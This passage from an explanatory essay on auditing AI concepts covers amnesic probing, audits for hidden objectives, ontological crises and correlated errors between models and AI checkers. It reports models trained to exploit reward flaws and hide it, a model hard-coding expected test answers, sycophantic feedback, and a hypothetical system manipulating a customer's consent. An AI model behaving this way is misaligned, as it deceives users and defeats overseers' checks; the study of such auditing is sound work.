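*x′* = *x* − (*w*·*x* / |*w*|²) *w*

For example, if *x* is (3, 4) and *w* is (0, 1), then *x′* is (3, 0), which leaves nothing for the probe to detect. Other directions may contain the same information, so they trained a new probe and repeated the step until new probes did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The rest of the network then predicted words from what remained. Deleting any direction might do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

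| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy, nothing removed (%) | Property removed (%) | Random directions removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. That accuracy was high because the input included the word to be predicted. When the researchers hid the word, removing the information still lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used the information in an earlier layer and no longer needed it.

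The test is reliable only if the deletion removes little besides the concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) and found that the original method removed far too much. It took out 765 directions to delete detailed parts of speech, and word accuracy fell to 14.6 per cent. Taking out 765 random directions lowered accuracy even further, to 4.9 per cent, so the fall was no evidence that the model used parts of speech. They then removed one direction for each of the 45 categories, calculated from the categories' average activations. Accuracy fell to 65.4 per cent, compared with 93.9 per cent for 45 random directions, which is much better evidence that the model uses parts of speech.

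A probe for truth may also give most weight to features that have little effect on the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a model instructed to mislabel true and false statements. Earlier work had shown that changing activations along the probe's direction affects such answers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for their influence on the answer changed up to 27 per cent of answers, while removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent. The gap was smaller, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. This is one probe on one model, but it suggests that a checker can't tell from the probe's weights alone which features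 affect the model's answers.

Finding no effect is harder to interpret. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read how many brackets were open, but on the harder tasks, deleting this information had no effect on accuracy. Blocking the single link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. Yet further tests indicated that the information about open brackets helps the network compute that link. Barez and colleagues add that language models often hold the same information in several places, so deleting one copy may change nothing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in vision networks, where swapping the activations of some parts changed the answer even though probes could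 read little from them.

If deleting a system's representation of deception makes the system approve frauds it used to refuse, the representation was probably affecting those decisions. Other decisions may depend on other parts of the network, so the checker would have to test the important ones separately.

### Looking for a hidden objective

A system may also use its concepts correctly while pursuing a goal nobody intended. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover such a goal. They trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how its developers reward it, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then examined the model, and three found it.

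That is encouraging, but four teams looking for one objective are a small sample, and nobody can repeat the test with people who already know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator instead of human teams. They produced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admits to. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from a particular company. A model that does this may still have the human concept of a flaw, and would then pass any check on that concept.

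The investigator had ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary conversation. The most useful extra tool generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Activations were less useful than well-chosen inputs like these. Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models, but slightly lowered it on the models that had learned to hide their behaviour best.

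The investigator sometimes had the evidence but did not see what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and never found the cheating. The difficulty here was working out what the model did with the concept.

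Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool's success on implanted behaviours carries over to natural ones. However, the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

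### Concepts that change after the check

A concept that governs the system's decisions today may later change. The simplest cause is further training. Barez and colleagues report that the directions representing features keep drifting after their meaning has settled, and that different parts of a network can take over a task while performance stays the same. A probe trained on one saved version of a model therefore works less well on another. If the probe starts to fail, the concept may have changed or only its representation may have moved, and the checker needs new tests to find out which.

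A system may also replace its whole model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal now refers to things that its new model may not contain, so it must reinterpret the goal before it can plan.

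The paper proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, and using the old values. Let φ translate from new to old and ψ from old to new. For each action *a*, let *T*₀ᵃ and *T*₁ᵃ be the tables of where that action leads in the old and new models. The agent looks for translations that make this total as small as possible:

Σₐ [*D*(*T*₁ᵃ, ψ *T*₀ᵃ φ) + *D*(*T*₀ᵃ, φ *T*₁ᵃ ψ)]

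where *D* is the KL divergence, and similar terms compare what the agent would see. In other words, translating a new state into the old model, acting there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as acting in the new model directly.

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand in the rightmost cell. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation found by a computer search matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third. The new middle cell counts as about half the old second cell and half the old third. The agent still goes to the right end, as hoped.

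The result is less satisfying if the agent's goal was to stand in the old third cell. The same translation would then give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell a value of about 0.5. Whether those values are right depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the third cell, but the translation uses only how the cells connect and what the agent sees. Comparing similarity structures has the same weakness. De Blanc calls his translation method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies.

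The paper assumes that designers write a goal and a model of the world in the same terms, which one critic considered unlikely. The critic also argued that a system that already extends its values well to new situations would very probably survive a crisis of this kind. That may be true, but confirming that two concepts match doesn't show how well the system extends them.

In a series of posts on LessWrong, Kaj Sotala considered the related problem of what happens to an old concept when a system acquires a new dimension. In one example, the inhabitants of a flat world have marked a rectangle as forbidden, and then discover height. They have to decide whether they may enter the rectangle from above. People faced a similar question when aeroplanes arrived, because landowners had never needed to say how far up their property went.

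Sotala suggested extending the concept in whatever way best serves the values the system already had, judged by its old model of the world. A physicist who learns that location isn't fundamental doesn't jump out of a sixth-floor window, because everyday physics still predicts what would happen to her. Similarly, a system that must stay in a box should keep using the everyday meaning of "in the box". Sotala hadn't worked out a rigorous version, and a commenter pointed out that the difficulty then becomes giving the system the right values to begin with.

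Another comment shows that the old concept may settle little about how people extend it to new cases. Countries control their airspace, but private landowners can't forbid aircraft from flying over their land. People therefore extended the idea of owning land upwards for countries but not for private landowners.

The concept of consent could need extending in the same way. Suppose that a system learns to predict exactly how a customer will respond to every possible wording of an offer. It tells her nothing false and puts no obvious pressure on her, but out of a million possible wordings it chooses the one that will make her say yes. People and the system may have agreed on every earlier case of manipulation without considering this one. The earlier check would have been correct, but it gives no reason to expect that people and the system will extend the concept in the same direction. LessWrong's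 *ontological crisis* entry adds that such changes could remain undetected until something goes wrong.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Developers can't read millions of outputs, so they often use one language model to check another. This gives good protection only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In another set of 349 models, which mostly answered questions with more options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

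Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but using models from different companies does not fully solve the problem. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for which company made each model. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the correct answer would then be counted as sharing an error, but such mistakes seem unlikely to explain all of it.

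When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

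Suppose a system misses 5 per cent of fraudulent sales, and so does its checker. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25 per cent of the frauds get past both. If the checker misses half of the frauds that the system misses, 2.5 per cent get through, which is ten times as many. The checker's accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing it separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

A mistake shared by the system and the checker may come from false information rather than from their concepts. If both rely on an inspection report that wrongly describes the roof as rotten, both may conclude that the roofer told the truth. A human checker who trusted the report would make the same mistake.

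Training a system against a checker can also teach it to pass the checker's tests without its concepts coming to match human ones.

### Four links

A good decision about consent therefore depends on at least four things:

- The system's concept matches the human one.
- The concept governs the decision.
- The concept still matches when the system makes the decision.
- The system has the relevant facts right, or someone notices that it doesn't.

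If each of these holds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all of them hold is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

A concept check shows only whether the concepts match at the time of the check. If the checker also intervenes on the activations, she can gather evidence about whether the concept governs the decisions she tests. Repeating the check after every update shortens the time a change can go unnoticed. Comparing concepts cannot establish that the inspection report is accurate. Even a perfect check, which raised the probability of a match to 1, would raise the total only to about 0.86.

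Independence matters much less here than it did for Loosemore's constraints, because a single failure is enough to cause an error, whereas many of the constraints had to fail together before the concept went wrong. If each of the four links holds with probability 0.95, the probability that all four hold is between 0.80 and 0.95, however their failures are related.
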